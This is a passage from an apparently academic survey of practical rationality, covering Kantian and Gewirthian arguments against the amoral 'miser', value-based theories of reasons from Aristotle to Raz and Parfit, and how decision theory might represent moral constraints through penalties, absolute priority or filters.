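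A different worry about step 6 is that the source of a property doesn't always have that property. The conventions of chess make some moves legal but are not themselves legal moves. So human choice might make things good without being good itself. The Kantian can reply that human choice is supposed to justify people's ends, whereas the conventions of chess aren't supposed to justify anyone's playing. If I thought my capacity for choice was worthless, it would be odd to think an end worth pursuing because I had chosen it.

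But something other than humanity might justify people's ends. Korsgaard thinks Aristotle searched for a source of value in much the same way and arrived at contemplation, the activity of understanding the world and its purpose. Doctors' work is valuable because people get ill. If the only good life were a doctor's, and doctors succeeded in making everyone healthy, there would be nothing left to live for. Aristotle therefore looked for an activity that would be worthwhile even if there were no illness to cure or injustice to correct.

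Korsgaard traces the disagreement to metaphysics. Aristotle believed that people could understand the purpose of the world and take part in it through contemplation. Kant denied that they could have such knowledge, and on her reading this is why he concluded that value must come from human beings. Step 5 therefore depends on a controversial view about where value comes from. People who think that a stranger's pain is bad in itself, whatever anyone chooses, will not accept that rational choice is the source of all value.

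### My humanity and yours

Suppose the miser accepts steps 1 to 7. He now regards his own humanity as an end in itself, and he understands that the baker next door must regard hers the same way. He can still reject step 8. Parents usually think they have a special reason to look after their own children, and they can see that other parents have the same kind of reason to look after theirs, but they don't conclude that they have to raise everybody's children. Similarly, the miser can admit that the baker's humanity matters to her as much as his matters to him, and continue to cheat her.

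Cullity and Gaut report a similar objection to the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. He argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* that to avoid solipsism, a person has to see herself as one agent among others who are equally real, and that this commits her to treating their pain as a reason for her to act. His critics reply that she has to mean the same thing by "pain" in both cases, but that judging someone else to be in pain needn't motivate her in the same way as judging that she is in pain herself.

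A Kantian could respond that the miser has misunderstood step 5. His ends are worth pursuing because he chose them rationally, and it doesn't matter that he was the one who chose them. If he says that only *his* rational choices count, he should be able to explain how they differ from the baker's, and his rationality can't be the difference. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks his own ends are simply good, but not to a miser who thinks only that his ends are good *for him*. He can say that each person's choices make things good for that person, which leaves him no difference to explain.

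Korsgaard has also argued that reasons are not private in this way. She compares them to the meanings of words, which speakers share. If the miser is standing on the baker's foot and she asks him to move, he hears her words as a reason rather than as mere noise, and ignoring that reason takes some effort.

This may be true of nearly everyone, and it describes ordinary conversation well. But understanding a reason isn't the same as accepting it as one's own. A chess player has to understand her opponent's reasons for attacking on the left if she wants to stop him, but she would lose if she adopted those reasons and helped him.

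### Gewirth's argument from what agents need

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach other people by a different route in *Reason and Morality* (1978). His argument doesn't require humanity to be the source of all value. It starts from what a person needs in order to act at all, and each step is supposed to be something that she must accept from her own point of view or else contradict herself:

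1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I can't act for any purpose without freedom and well-being. (Freedom here is control over my own behaviour, and well-being includes general conditions of action such as life and health.)
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that I have a right to them, and that other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
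5. I must hold that I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect her own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people her actions affect.

The argument depends most on step 4, which moves from a claim about what a person needs to a claim about what other people ought to do. Gewirth defends this step by supposing that the person denies having the right. She would then have to accept that others may take away her freedom and well-being. But she has just agreed that she must have them, so she seems to contradict herself.

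It isn't clear that she is. "I must have this" is about what she needs, while "they may take it" is about what others are permitted to do. Two shipwrecked sailors might struggle over a plank that can support only one of them. Each needs the plank to go on pursuing any purpose at all and will fight for it, but neither has to think the other is wrong to fight back. Gewirth's defenders can reply that freedom and well-being, unlike most things people want, aren't optional, but the same is true of the sailors' lives.

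The argument looks better than it is partly because "ought" in step 4 can mean two things. It might mean that it would be best from my point of view if others left me alone. I can hardly deny that, but then step 6 means only that it would be best from *your* point of view if I left you alone, which the miser already knows. Or it might mean that others have a reason to leave me alone whether or not it suits them. Step 6 then does lead to a moral principle, but the first three steps don't show that I have to make this stronger claim.

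### What the miser can still deny

This might not have surprised Kant. In a footnote in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, which Korsgaard quotes to disagree with it, he described a supremely rational being who carefully works out how to get the greatest sum of what it wants, yet might never suspect that there is a moral law. He added that if the law weren't given to us from within, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he had already called our awareness of the law a "fact of reason" and no longer tried to derive it from anything else.

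So Kant himself thought that someone could be rational about means without being bound by morality. His modern followers hope to show otherwise, but the arguments above don't succeed. Those arguments do give someone who pursues her ends as though they were really worthwhile some reason to value her own capacity to choose. But the content claim requires that she also have a reason to respect other people's capacity, and Korsgaard and Gewirth both assume that she has one at the step where they need to prove it.

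This doesn't prove that there is no such reason. Williams's account of reasons leaves room for one, though Cullity and Gaut think the account puts the burden of proof on those who believe there is one. The Kantian arguments haven't met that burden for a miser who makes no moral claims of his own.

These arguments have much more force against people who do make such claims. Suppose that the factory upstream poisons the manager's drinking water. If she is merely annoyed, as she might be by bad weather, she is no more committed than the miser. But she will probably say that the owners had no right to do it, and that they ought to have stopped whether or not it was in their interest. If so, she has accepted the strong version of Gewirth's fourth step. If she thinks she has this right simply because she is a person with a life to lead, she can't consistently deny it to the families downstream.

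## The view that rational choice means responding to what is valuable

Kantians look for something the miser already accepts that commits him to respecting his neighbours. According to an older tradition, reasons come from what is worth pursuing or respecting, so the miser has reasons to respect his neighbours whatever he already accepts. On this view, he overlooks those reasons, much as a man who ignores a stain spreading across his ceiling overlooks evidence of a leak. Both men may be consistent, but consistency isn't enough for rationality if being rational means responding to reasons.

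### Wisdom and cleverness

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever end one has set. It deserves praise if the end is noble, but if the end is bad it is "mere smartness". Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but a wise person also aims at the right things. Aristotle grants that a clever bad man can deliberate correctly in a sense, since he gets what he set out to get. But what he gets is a great evil, and deliberating well is a good thing, so Aristotle distinguishes deliberating well about a particular end from deliberating well without qualification. The madman who starts a nuclear war deliberates superbly about his particular end, but not well without qualification.

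Aristotle thinks practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best. He argues that only a good person can see that this premise is true, because wickedness distorts people's view of it. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

It is unclear how much of this is a claim about reason. Aristotle also writes that virtue makes people aim at the right mark and that practical wisdom makes them take the right means. An instrumentalist could agree, and add that the wicked man has a bad character but reasons well. In another passage, Aristotle seems to describe practical wisdom as a true grasp of the end itself, which would make the wicked man's failure a failure of reason. Scholars have long disputed whether that passage refers to the end or to what leads to it.

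Aristotle also reports that everyone who defines virtue adds that it accords with the "right rule", which other translators call "right reason", and he identifies this rule with practical wisdom. Later writers made more of the phrase. Cicero had a speaker in *On the Republic* define true law as right reason in agreement with nature, and Thomas Aquinas defined prudence as right reason about things to be done. For these writers, reason can go wrong about ends even when every calculation is sound. (Jacko appeals to the same tradition, but his argument requires only that people respect what they know.)

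If only good people can see the starting point, an Aristotelian has no argument that will persuade the miser. This isn't absurd, since a piano can need tuning even if a tone-deaf man can't hear that it does. But the comparison assumes that the miser is failing to see something real.

### Engaging with value and respecting it

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) describes in more detail the reasons a person can miss. He assumes that if something has value apart from its consequences, this value is a reason for everyone to engage with it and to respect it. His examples include a beautiful piece of music and a detailed understanding of Kant. How people engage with a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. They engage with a concert by listening, playing or conducting, and with Kant's philosophy by thinking it over and raising objections. Respecting a thing includes not harming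 it and protecting it from harm, so someone who never goes to concerts can still respect music by not damaging violins.

Such a reason can exist even when nobody can act on it. Raz has a reason to hear Claudio Abbado conduct tonight even if the concert has sold out. But he has no reason to attend the drinking party that Plato described in the *Symposium*, because that is impossible in a deeper way. Raz admits that he can't say in general which kinds of impossibility rule out a reason.

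Reasons for means come from these reasons. According to Raz's facilitative principle, a person who has an undefeated reason to do something also has a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the available plans that would help her do it, whether or not doing it is among her ends. He imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She plainly has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to then deny that she has a reason to buy food. A desire-based theory gives her a reason to buy food only if the child's crying disturbs her or she fears prosecution. Like Darwall, Raz also denies that adopting a murderous end gives anyone a reason to take the means to it.

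Raz's example of a choice between three films, when he can see only one, shows why the word "undefeated" matters. Films A and B are equally good choices, and both are better than C. He has a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but none to buy one for C, although C is also worth seeing.

A person's goals do make some difference to his reasons. If a man is trying to run a marathon every day in August, today's marathon is crucial for him, whereas for anyone else it is just a chance to find out what running one feels like. Raz explains this by saying that goals activate or strengthen reasons that already apply to people conditionally. Only goals worth pursuing do this, so a torturer's dedication to his work gives him no additional reason to do it.

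### A malfunction instead of a broken rule

If having an end doesn't give people a reason to take the means, it is hard to explain what is wrong with those who don't take them. Raz describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she must make an offer to buy it, but says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong whether or not the car is worth buying.

Many philosophers would say that she breaks a requirement not to combine these attitudes, which is the wide-scope reading of the means-end principle. Raz argues that this reading does not do what its defenders want if the requirement gives people reasons. A poisoner who intends to kill but hasn't bought the poison would have a reason to end that combination, either by giving up the murder or by buying the poison. Since people have reason to do whatever would make them conform to their reasons, he would have a reason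 to buy the poison after all.

John Broome objected with an example in which you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. Surely the prospect of hunger gives you no reason at all to kill yourself. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, a reply to critics published later in 2005, Raz answers that there may be such a reason, but one so weak that mentioning it would be misleading. That answer is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who reject the principle behind Raz's argument, at least in its fully general form, and they can keep the wide-scope requirement.

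Raz's own explanation is that the car buyer's capacity to respond to reasons, as she sees them, isn't working properly. This may not make the results worse. For example, a poisoner who dithers until his intended victim has emigrated is irrational, but everyone is better off. Raz doesn't think the poisoner had any reason to function better on that occasion. Hearing is a valuable capacity, but this doesn't give every sound value. Similarly, he thinks that being rational about how to commit a murder has no value.

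Raz describes a smoker who wants to quit and believes that stopping at once is the only method that will work, but is still working up the nerve to do it. This man isn't irrational, at least not yet, because not every delay is a malfunction.

The "myth" in Raz's title is that choosing means has its own standards of rationality. Raz thinks the faults people show in choosing means also occur in choosing ends. A lecturer who believes she should care how well she teaches, but through weakness of will doesn't, fails in the same way as a colleague who does care but never gets round to commenting on essays. Chronic ditherers fail to settle on ends as well as on means. If Raz is right, an instrumentalist can't treat means-end rationality as a separate and less mysterious kind of rationality.

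But the lecturer already believes that she should care about her teaching, whereas the miser doesn't believe that he should care about his neighbours. He therefore need not be weak-willed, indecisive or in any inner conflict. To criticize him, Raz must claim that value gives people reasons whether or not they want what is valuable.

### The man with the radios and the man who ignores Tuesdays

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) contrasts desire-based theories of reasons with value-based theories, in which facts about what is good or worth achieving provide the reasons. He thinks the two are easy to confuse because people mostly want things that are worth having. Desires also matter indirectly in a value-based theory, since fulfilling one may give pleasure and frustrating one may be distracting. The theories disagree most deeply about whether people have reasons for their desires,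 which is why philosophers have imagined people with very odd ones.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who, whenever he sees a radio that is off, tries to turn it on. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, stress that this is not a reflex. The man will enter a room because he thinks there are radios in it, but not if he thinks somebody has wired them to explosives. Quinn concluded that this state may explain why the man turns on a radio but "does not make the act sensible". He thought a desire can make an act sensible only if the person sees something good in what he wants.

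Smithies and Weiss agree with Quinn that the man has no reason to turn on radios, but they argue for this, whereas Quinn relied on intuition. They hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for him to believe, on reflection, that he has one. They mean reasons that bear on what it is rational for him to do given his limited information. When the radio man asks himself why he keeps turning on radios, he finds nothing that counts in favor of it.

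But they explain the case differently. In their view, the man lacks any *feeling* of attraction to turning on radios. If he felt drawn to it, he would have at least some reason to do it. So the example counts against the idea that a bare disposition to act provides reasons, but it doesn't show that desires never do. The two explanations have different implications for someone like Caligula, who is strongly attracted to other people's suffering. Smithies and Weiss's account seems to imply that he has some reason to cause it, though other reasons may defeat it. A value-based theorist can say that he has none, provided she also denies that pleasure in cruelty is worth having.

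Parfit's own example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is more troubling for desire-based theories. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. He knows the agony will be his and that he will hate it as much as anyone would when it comes.

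According to the simplest desire-based theory, the man has most reason to choose the agony, because that choice best fits what he wants now. Most people find this very hard to believe. Pain doesn't matter less because of the day of the week, and someone who thinks otherwise seems to be mistaken about what to care about.

A desire-based theorist might reply that the man would start to care if he imagined Tuesday vividly enough. Perhaps he would, but his reason to avoid agony would then depend on how his imagination happens to affect him. The theorist might also reply that he will desperately want the pain to stop once it starts, and that this future desire counts against his choice. This is more plausible, but it doesn't explain why a desire he doesn't yet have, and doesn't now care about, should give him a reason today. The obvious explanation is the value-based theorist's, that the pain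 will be bad for him whatever he thinks of it now. The desire-based theorist can also accept the result, and say that a man like this would be so alien that ordinary intuitions about him are weak evidence.

The Tuesday example is quite good evidence that a person can have reasons that don't depend on his present desires. But it concerns only the man's own pain. A miser could agree that his own agony matters every day of the week and still deny that he has any reason to care about the baker's.

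### Mistaken or callous, but not irrational

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon agrees that reasons don't generally come from desires, but he resists calling people irrational whenever they ignore a good reason. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he reserved the term for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgments about reasons. A woman who judges that she has compelling reason to see a doctor, but still doesn't intend to go, is irrational. A man who fails to see that his wife's misery counts against how he treats her is mistaken, and probably callous, but it seems wrong to call him irrational.

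Broome has a further argument for limiting the word "rational" to coherence. He thinks that whether a person is rational depends only on her mind, while her reasons depend on the world. In his example, Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she isn't irrational if she eats it. Parfit accounts for such cases by making reasons depend on the facts and rationality on beliefs. On his view, if someone wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to jump.

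Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, who define rationality as responding to reasons, reply that only the reasons a person *possesses* count, roughly those that her evidence makes available to her. Lois doesn't possess the reason the salmonella gives her not to eat the fish, so she can eat it and be fully rational.

The ordinary view of belief supports this account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most epistemologists think a person who fails to respond to her evidence is to that extent not rational, however consistent she is. If a man is irrational when he looks at the stain on his ceiling and concludes that the roof is sound, it is fair to ask why a factory manager isn't irrational when she reads a report on what solvent does to drinking water and pours solvent into the river anyway.

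Defenders of Scanlon's view can answer that a man may honestly misjudge the strength of his evidence without any inner conflict, and that "mistaken" is the better word for him too. If "irrational" just means failing to respond to the reasons one has, then calling the manager irrational adds nothing to the charge that she had such reasons and ignored them. This sense of the word makes the content claim easier to defend but less informative to her.

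Whether the manager is irrational also depends on what it takes to possess a reason. She knows that the solvent will make people ill. If knowing this is enough, she possesses a reason not to pour it, however little she cares. If she must also be able to see that this fact counts against pouring, a sufficiently callous manager might not possess the reason, and her callousness would then protect her from the charge of irrationality. A defender of the content claim therefore needs the less demanding account, and has to accept that someone can be irrational even though nothing looks wrong from her own point of view.

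### Is incoherence a failure to respond to reasons?

Kiesewetter and Lord also hope to explain incoherence as a failure to respond to reasons. For example, no body of evidence sufficiently supports both believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't, so anyone who believes both has at least one belief that their evidence doesn't sufficiently support.

The shopper with the bike is a problem for them because her reasons permit each of her attitudes. Lord suggests that deciding to go gives her a new reason to get on the bike. Kiesewetter suggests that she has a reason not to keep intentions she won't carry out, because they tend to waste effort. Lord's answer revives the idea that people can create reasons by making decisions, though he could limit it to decisions that were already permissible. Kiesewetter's reason seems too weak when an idle intention does the shopper no harm.

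Degrees of belief raise the same problem. A person's evidence might permit her to be either 60 or 61 percent confident that it will rain, and so either 40 or 39 percent confident that it won't. If she is 61 percent confident of rain and 40 percent confident of no rain, each attitude is permissible, but together they add up to 101 percent. One reply is that such evidence supports a single imprecise degree of confidence rather than permitting several exact ones.

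If the reduction works, instrumentalists lose the one requirement they thought they could keep without assuming that anything is worth pursuing. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees with Raz that people can do without a special means-end requirement, but denies that all structure in practical reasoning reduces to the reasons that people appear to have. Much of that structure concerns what a value calls for. If I want to respect your privacy when your door is shut, I knock and wait for an answer. Knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in here, not a means of producing a world with more respect for privacy.

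The editor who refuses to print a fabricated story, even to frighten ten other papers into honesty, can reason in this way. Sylvan's account gives the coherence claim a better basis than Jacko's appeal to efficiency, which worked only for values that a person weighs against others. But the structure Sylvan describes depends on what the person values, so someone who sees no value in privacy can intrude on others without breaking any requirement of this kind.

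### Reasons for everyone, and reasons that win

Even if rationality means responding to the reasons one possesses, we need two more premises to show that disregarding moral values is irrational. One is that moral reasons apply to everyone. Raz assumes this when he writes that value is a reason "for everyone". He acknowledges that some people don't share his assumption, and he doesn't argue for it in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. Annabel's case makes the premise attractive, because her child's hunger seems to be a reason for her to feed him even if she doesn't want to. But an instrumentalist can say that Annabel is a dreadful mother who has no reason to change.

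The other premise concerns the strength of moral reasons. Everyone may have a reason to go to tonight's concert, but hardly anyone who stays at home is irrational, because people have other things to do that are at least as worthwhile. If moral reasons were like this, the miser could admit that he had them and go on as before without being irrational. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick feared something similar, because he could find no way to show that it is more rational to pursue the general good than one's own interest when the two conflict.

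For the factory manager to be irrational in pouring the solvent, her moral reasons not to pour it must *defeat* her reasons to pour it. It isn't enough that nothing outweighs the moral reasons, because if the two sides were tied, she could rationally choose either. In his *Reprise*, Raz considers a holiday on a Greek island, a holiday in the American Southwest, and staying at home to write. He knows that he has an undefeated reason for each, and he isn't irrational if he doesn't go to Greece.

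Reasons to respect things give way to other reasons less often than reasons to engage with them do. A person can engage with very few of the things worth engaging with, so most reasons to engage give way to others. But a person can refrain from harming a thousand people at once, usually with little sacrifice. If proper disposal would merely reduce the manager's bonus, it is hard to believe that the bonus matters as much as the families' drinking water. If it would close the only employer in town, she has serious reasons on both sides. A value-based theorist who thinks that she still mustn't pour has to explain why the families' claim isn't just another reason to be weighed against the rest.

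## Whether decision theory can stay neutral about ends and represent respect

How weighing works partly determines whether the families' claim is just another reason to weigh against the rest. Decision theory is the most exact account of weighing. It studies how an agent's preferences and beliefs should fit together when she can't be sure what her choices will lead to. It suits instrumentalists because a saint and a poisoner can both use it, so it seems to explain rational choice without taking a view about what is worth wanting. Critics doubt that it can be neutral about ends, or that it can represent people who treat a value as a limit on what they may do.

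### Utilities and outcomes

In the orthodox version, expected utility theory, each option may lead to several outcomes, and each outcome has a utility. To find the expected utility of an option *A*, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

*EU(A) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)*

A rational agent prefers the option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. If relief has a utility of 90, a complete cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected utility of 90 and B and C each have 0. Jill should prescribe drug A, although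 she knows that it isn't the best drug for him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains where such numbers come from. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then offer her a choice between Bangkok and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, adjusting the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three-quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The number describes only her preferences. It doesn't measure pleasure, and we can't use it to tell whether Bangkok matters more to her than to somebody else.

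In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, whether or not she ever does the sum. The axioms are roughly these:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble on A or some third thing to a gamble on B or that same thing, at the same odds.
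- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B, provided the chance of C is small enough. (Similarly, she prefers a certain B to the gamble if the chance of A is small enough.)

None of these mentions an end, and neither does the best-known argument for transitivity. If a woman prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, she will trade A for B and B for C, and then pay a small fee to get A back. She now has what she started with, minus the fee, and the same preferences would lead her to repeat the trades.

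In this theory, outcomes represent what the agent wants for its own sake, and acts matter only for the outcomes they may lead to. This division doesn't necessarily match the distinction between final and instrumental value, because an outcome is just the point at which the modeler stops describing. A model of the warehouse manager's week could stop at her profits, even if she wants those only to pay for her daughter's education. So the theory doesn't prove the presupposition claim. It also doesn't require anyone to value acts only for their effects, because the description of an outcome can include the act itself and the agent's motive. A woman who keeps promises for their own sake can count "I kept my word" as part of the outcome.

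Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that utility theory still isn't neutral, because efficiency is itself a value that people may reject in favour of others, such as trustworthiness or beneficence. This is a fair objection to anyone who recommends efficiency as a way of life, but it is less damaging to the modern form of the theory. A person who always puts her word before her convenience can satisfy every axiom, and the utilities that represent her preferences will be higher for outcomes in which she keeps her word.

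### Maurice's holidays

John Broome found a more serious problem for neutrality. He imagines Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are circular, so Maurice seems to violate transitivity.

Maurice has an excuse. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he will look like a coward. If he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, he won't. He therefore distinguishes two outcomes that an observer would call by the same name, and he ranks everything in a straight line:

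1. home, when the alternative was Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, when the alternative was mountaineering

The excuse is quite reasonable, but anybody could use it. Suppose the description of every outcome includes what the person turned down. Maurice's three choices then involve six different outcomes, each appearing in only one choice. Preferences can violate transitivity only if the same outcome appears in more than one comparison, so transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices between pairs of holidays.

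Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, turned this into a dilemma for "moderate Humeans", who think that preferences can be irrational only by being inconsistent with one another. Most instrumentalists are moderate Humeans. The steps of the argument appear in Mamou (2018), *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. There are two ways to stop everyone from using Maurice's excuse. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Either way, some preferences are irrational however well they fit with the rest, which a moderate Humean can't accept. Broome concludes that she has to allow any pattern of preferences at all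 among the options people could actually choose between, so her view is barely moderate.

James Dreier replied on the Humean's behalf that Maurice's own concerns can settle whether his preferences are irrational. We can ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home *because* of how it would look to refuse the mountains. If he does, he should also prefer staying at home when the alternative was Rome, which involves no cowardice, to mountaineering. He could never face that choice, but he can have a preference about it. If he has no such preference, or had never noticed that his preferences were circular, then worry about looking like a coward doesn't excuse them and they are irrational. Transitivity can then rule out some preferences without anyone having to decide whether looking like a coward is worth worrying about.

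Mamou objects that the test can fail people who have a good explanation for their preferences. Mauricette, for example, has the same circle of preferences as Maurice. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. She does not rank staying at home, having turned down Rome, above skiing, yet she seems no less rational than Maurice. Dreier could extend his test to every comparison of this kind, but Mamou thinks it is too much to expect people to examine a long list of impossible choices to count as rational.

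That would be a heavy burden if people had to do it in advance. It is lighter if they need to answer only when somebody points to a circle, and Mauricette has an answer. What she cares about is going to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so that is the outcome to divide. With that repair, Dreier's reply seems good enough to save the moderate Humean. Its price is that nobody can convict a person of inconsistency merely by watching what she chooses, since we also have to know what she cares about. (Mamou accepts something similar. He thinks decision theory presupposes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and can't itself settle which descriptions are legitimate.)

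Even if Broome is right, his conclusion gives morality only limited support. His principles require people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Parfit's man who ignores pain on Tuesdays would break such a principle, because he cares which day the pain falls on. The miser has the opposite fault, since he is indifferent to whether the baker eats, which seems to matter a great deal. A ban on groundless preferences doesn't rule out groundless indifference. One could object that the miser's preference for his own comfort over the baker's is groundless, but that requires showing that whose comfort it is can't justify a preference, and the Kantians were unable to show that.

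### Sen's apples

The economist Amartya Sen criticized the theory on different grounds in *Rational Fools* (1977), complaining that economists had reduced several motives to one. Peter and Schmid (2005), introducing a *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list the three he distinguished as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If reports of torture make a man feel ill and he campaigns against it partly for relief, he acts from sympathy, because his own welfare is involved. If the reports don't make him feel worse, but he thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, his motive is commitment. According to the summary in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), a committed person may choose something that leads to an outcome she doesn't subjectively prefer.

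In Sen's illustration, two boys find two apples, one large and one small. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second wonders why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. Sen thought the first boy's anger showed that he would have chosen the small apple out of commitment, because sympathy would have left him pleased at his friend's enjoyment. Peacock, who reads the boy as following a norm, discusses Geoffrey Brennan's doubt that the example shows commitment. The doubt is reasonable, because the boy may have wanted the large apple all along and expected his politeness to get it for him.

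Sen later gave a case that bears more directly on the axioms. A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the bowl, so he politely takes nothing. If there had been two, he would have taken one. This breaks a standard condition called contraction consistency, which requires that an option permissible in one set remain permissible in any smaller set that still contains it. The guest may take the apple on the left when there are two, but not once the one on the right is removed. No single ranking of "this apple", "that apple" and "nothing" can represent his choices.

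Maurice's remedy works here too. Taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking an apple and leaving one behind, and the guest is consistent once we describe the outcomes this way. Broome could allow this because politeness is a good reason to prefer one outcome to the other, and Dreier could allow it because the guest cares about politeness. They would disagree about a guest who refused the apple only because taking it would leave an even number of grapes.

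Whether Sen's committed person is a counterexample to decision theory depends on what "preference" means. If it means a ranking of outcomes by one's own welfare, then committed people do act against their preferences, but the axioms don't require preferences to be about welfare. If it means a ranking of outcomes by everything the person takes to matter, then she prefers what she is committed to, and the theory can represent her. Sen's criticism applies to economists who prove results about preferences in the wide sense and then draw conclusions about welfare. But the wide sense also leaves the theory unable to distinguish some motives. Two guests may leave the last apple and have identical utilities, although one enjoys being polite and the other would secretly much rather eat it.

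### A penalty, a priority and a filter

A promise or a stranger's life is harder to represent than good manners, because many people think they mustn't break the promise or kill the stranger even to achieve something much better. The most obvious way to represent such a constraint is to give violations a large negative utility. For example, if a view allows killing an innocent person only to save a thousand others, decision theory can treat killing as a thousand times as bad as letting someone die.

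To represent respect for truthfulness, the penalty must fall on what the agent herself does now. If the editor who cares about truthful reporting gives every fabricated story the same penalty, she will print one to prevent ten by other people. If she penalises only her own fabrications, she will refuse to do that, but she would still print one today to stop herself from printing two next week. Utilities can depend on who acts and when, although this is odd in a theory of good and bad outcomes.

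A finite penalty also seems to make the constraint negotiable, since a large enough benefit will outweigh it. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that orthodox expected utility theory can represent even absolute constraints by putting an upper limit on the utility of everything else. Suppose that the utility of saving lives rises towards 100 but never reaches it, while killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a certain killing. A risk of killing below 10 percent can still be worth taking, because the expected penalty is less than 100.

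This is ingenious, but the ceiling creates its own problems. If saving *n* lives has a utility of 100(1 − 0.9ⁿ), then saving one person is worth 10 and saving fifty is worth about 99.5. An agent who adopts these utilities to respect people's lives would rather save fifty people for certain than take a 99 percent chance of saving a million, because the gamble is worth at most 99.

Another approach is to give the constraint absolute priority. Each outcome gets two scores, the first for whether the agent violates the constraint (−1 if she does, 0 if she doesn't) and the second for everything else. She compares options by the first score, and looks at the second only to break ties. Take three outcomes:

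- A: no violation, and $100
- B: no violation, and nothing
- C: a violation, and $1 million

She prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose she can choose either B for certain or a gamble that yields C with probability *p* and A otherwise. The gamble's expected first score is −*p* and B's is 0, so she chooses B, however small *p* is and however much money is at stake.

This violates continuity and can't be reproduced with ordinary utilities. If *u*(A) is 1, *u*(B) is 0 and *u*(C) is −*k*, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*) − *pk*, which is more than 0 whenever *p* is less than 1/(1 + *k*). A larger *k* lowers the tolerable risk, but never to zero.

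Someone who thinks one thing matters infinitely more than another isn't obviously irrational. Her preferences can be complete and transitive, and they can satisfy independence. They violate continuity only because continuity rules out infinite differences in importance. Ruling those out is a judgment about what matters, so a decision theory that treats continuity as a requirement of rationality gives up some neutrality about ends.

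Absolute priority requires too much in practice. Almost anything a person does carries some chance of killing somebody. If she must minimise that chance before considering anything else, she can't drive a friend to the airport, and she will hardly ever consider the second score.

The remaining approach uses the constraint as a filter. The agent discards the options that violate it, then picks the best of what is left. The warehouse manager uses such a filter when she rejects both plans because each includes unpaid work. Gauthier's constrained maximiser also refuses to exploit her partners, but she adopted that policy for gain. A filter fits how many conscientious people describe themselves, because they don't weigh the forbidden options. But it gives no guidance when every option is forbidden, whereas absolute priority at least favours the option least likely to violate the constraint.

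A filter also needs a rule about risk, because discarding every option with any chance of a violation would leave almost no options. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance if people ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. Ignoring small chances requires choosing a threshold. In the illustration below, an act would save 5,000 lives at some risk of killing one innocent person. The plain penalty counts each life saved as 1 and a killing as −1,000, the capped version uses the ceiling of 100, and the filter discards any option with a risk above 5 percent.

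| Risk of killing | Plain penalty | Penalty with a ceiling | Absolute priority | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Act | Act | Refrain | Act |
| 8% | Act | Act | Refrain | Refrain |
| 20% | Act | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| 100% | Act | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |

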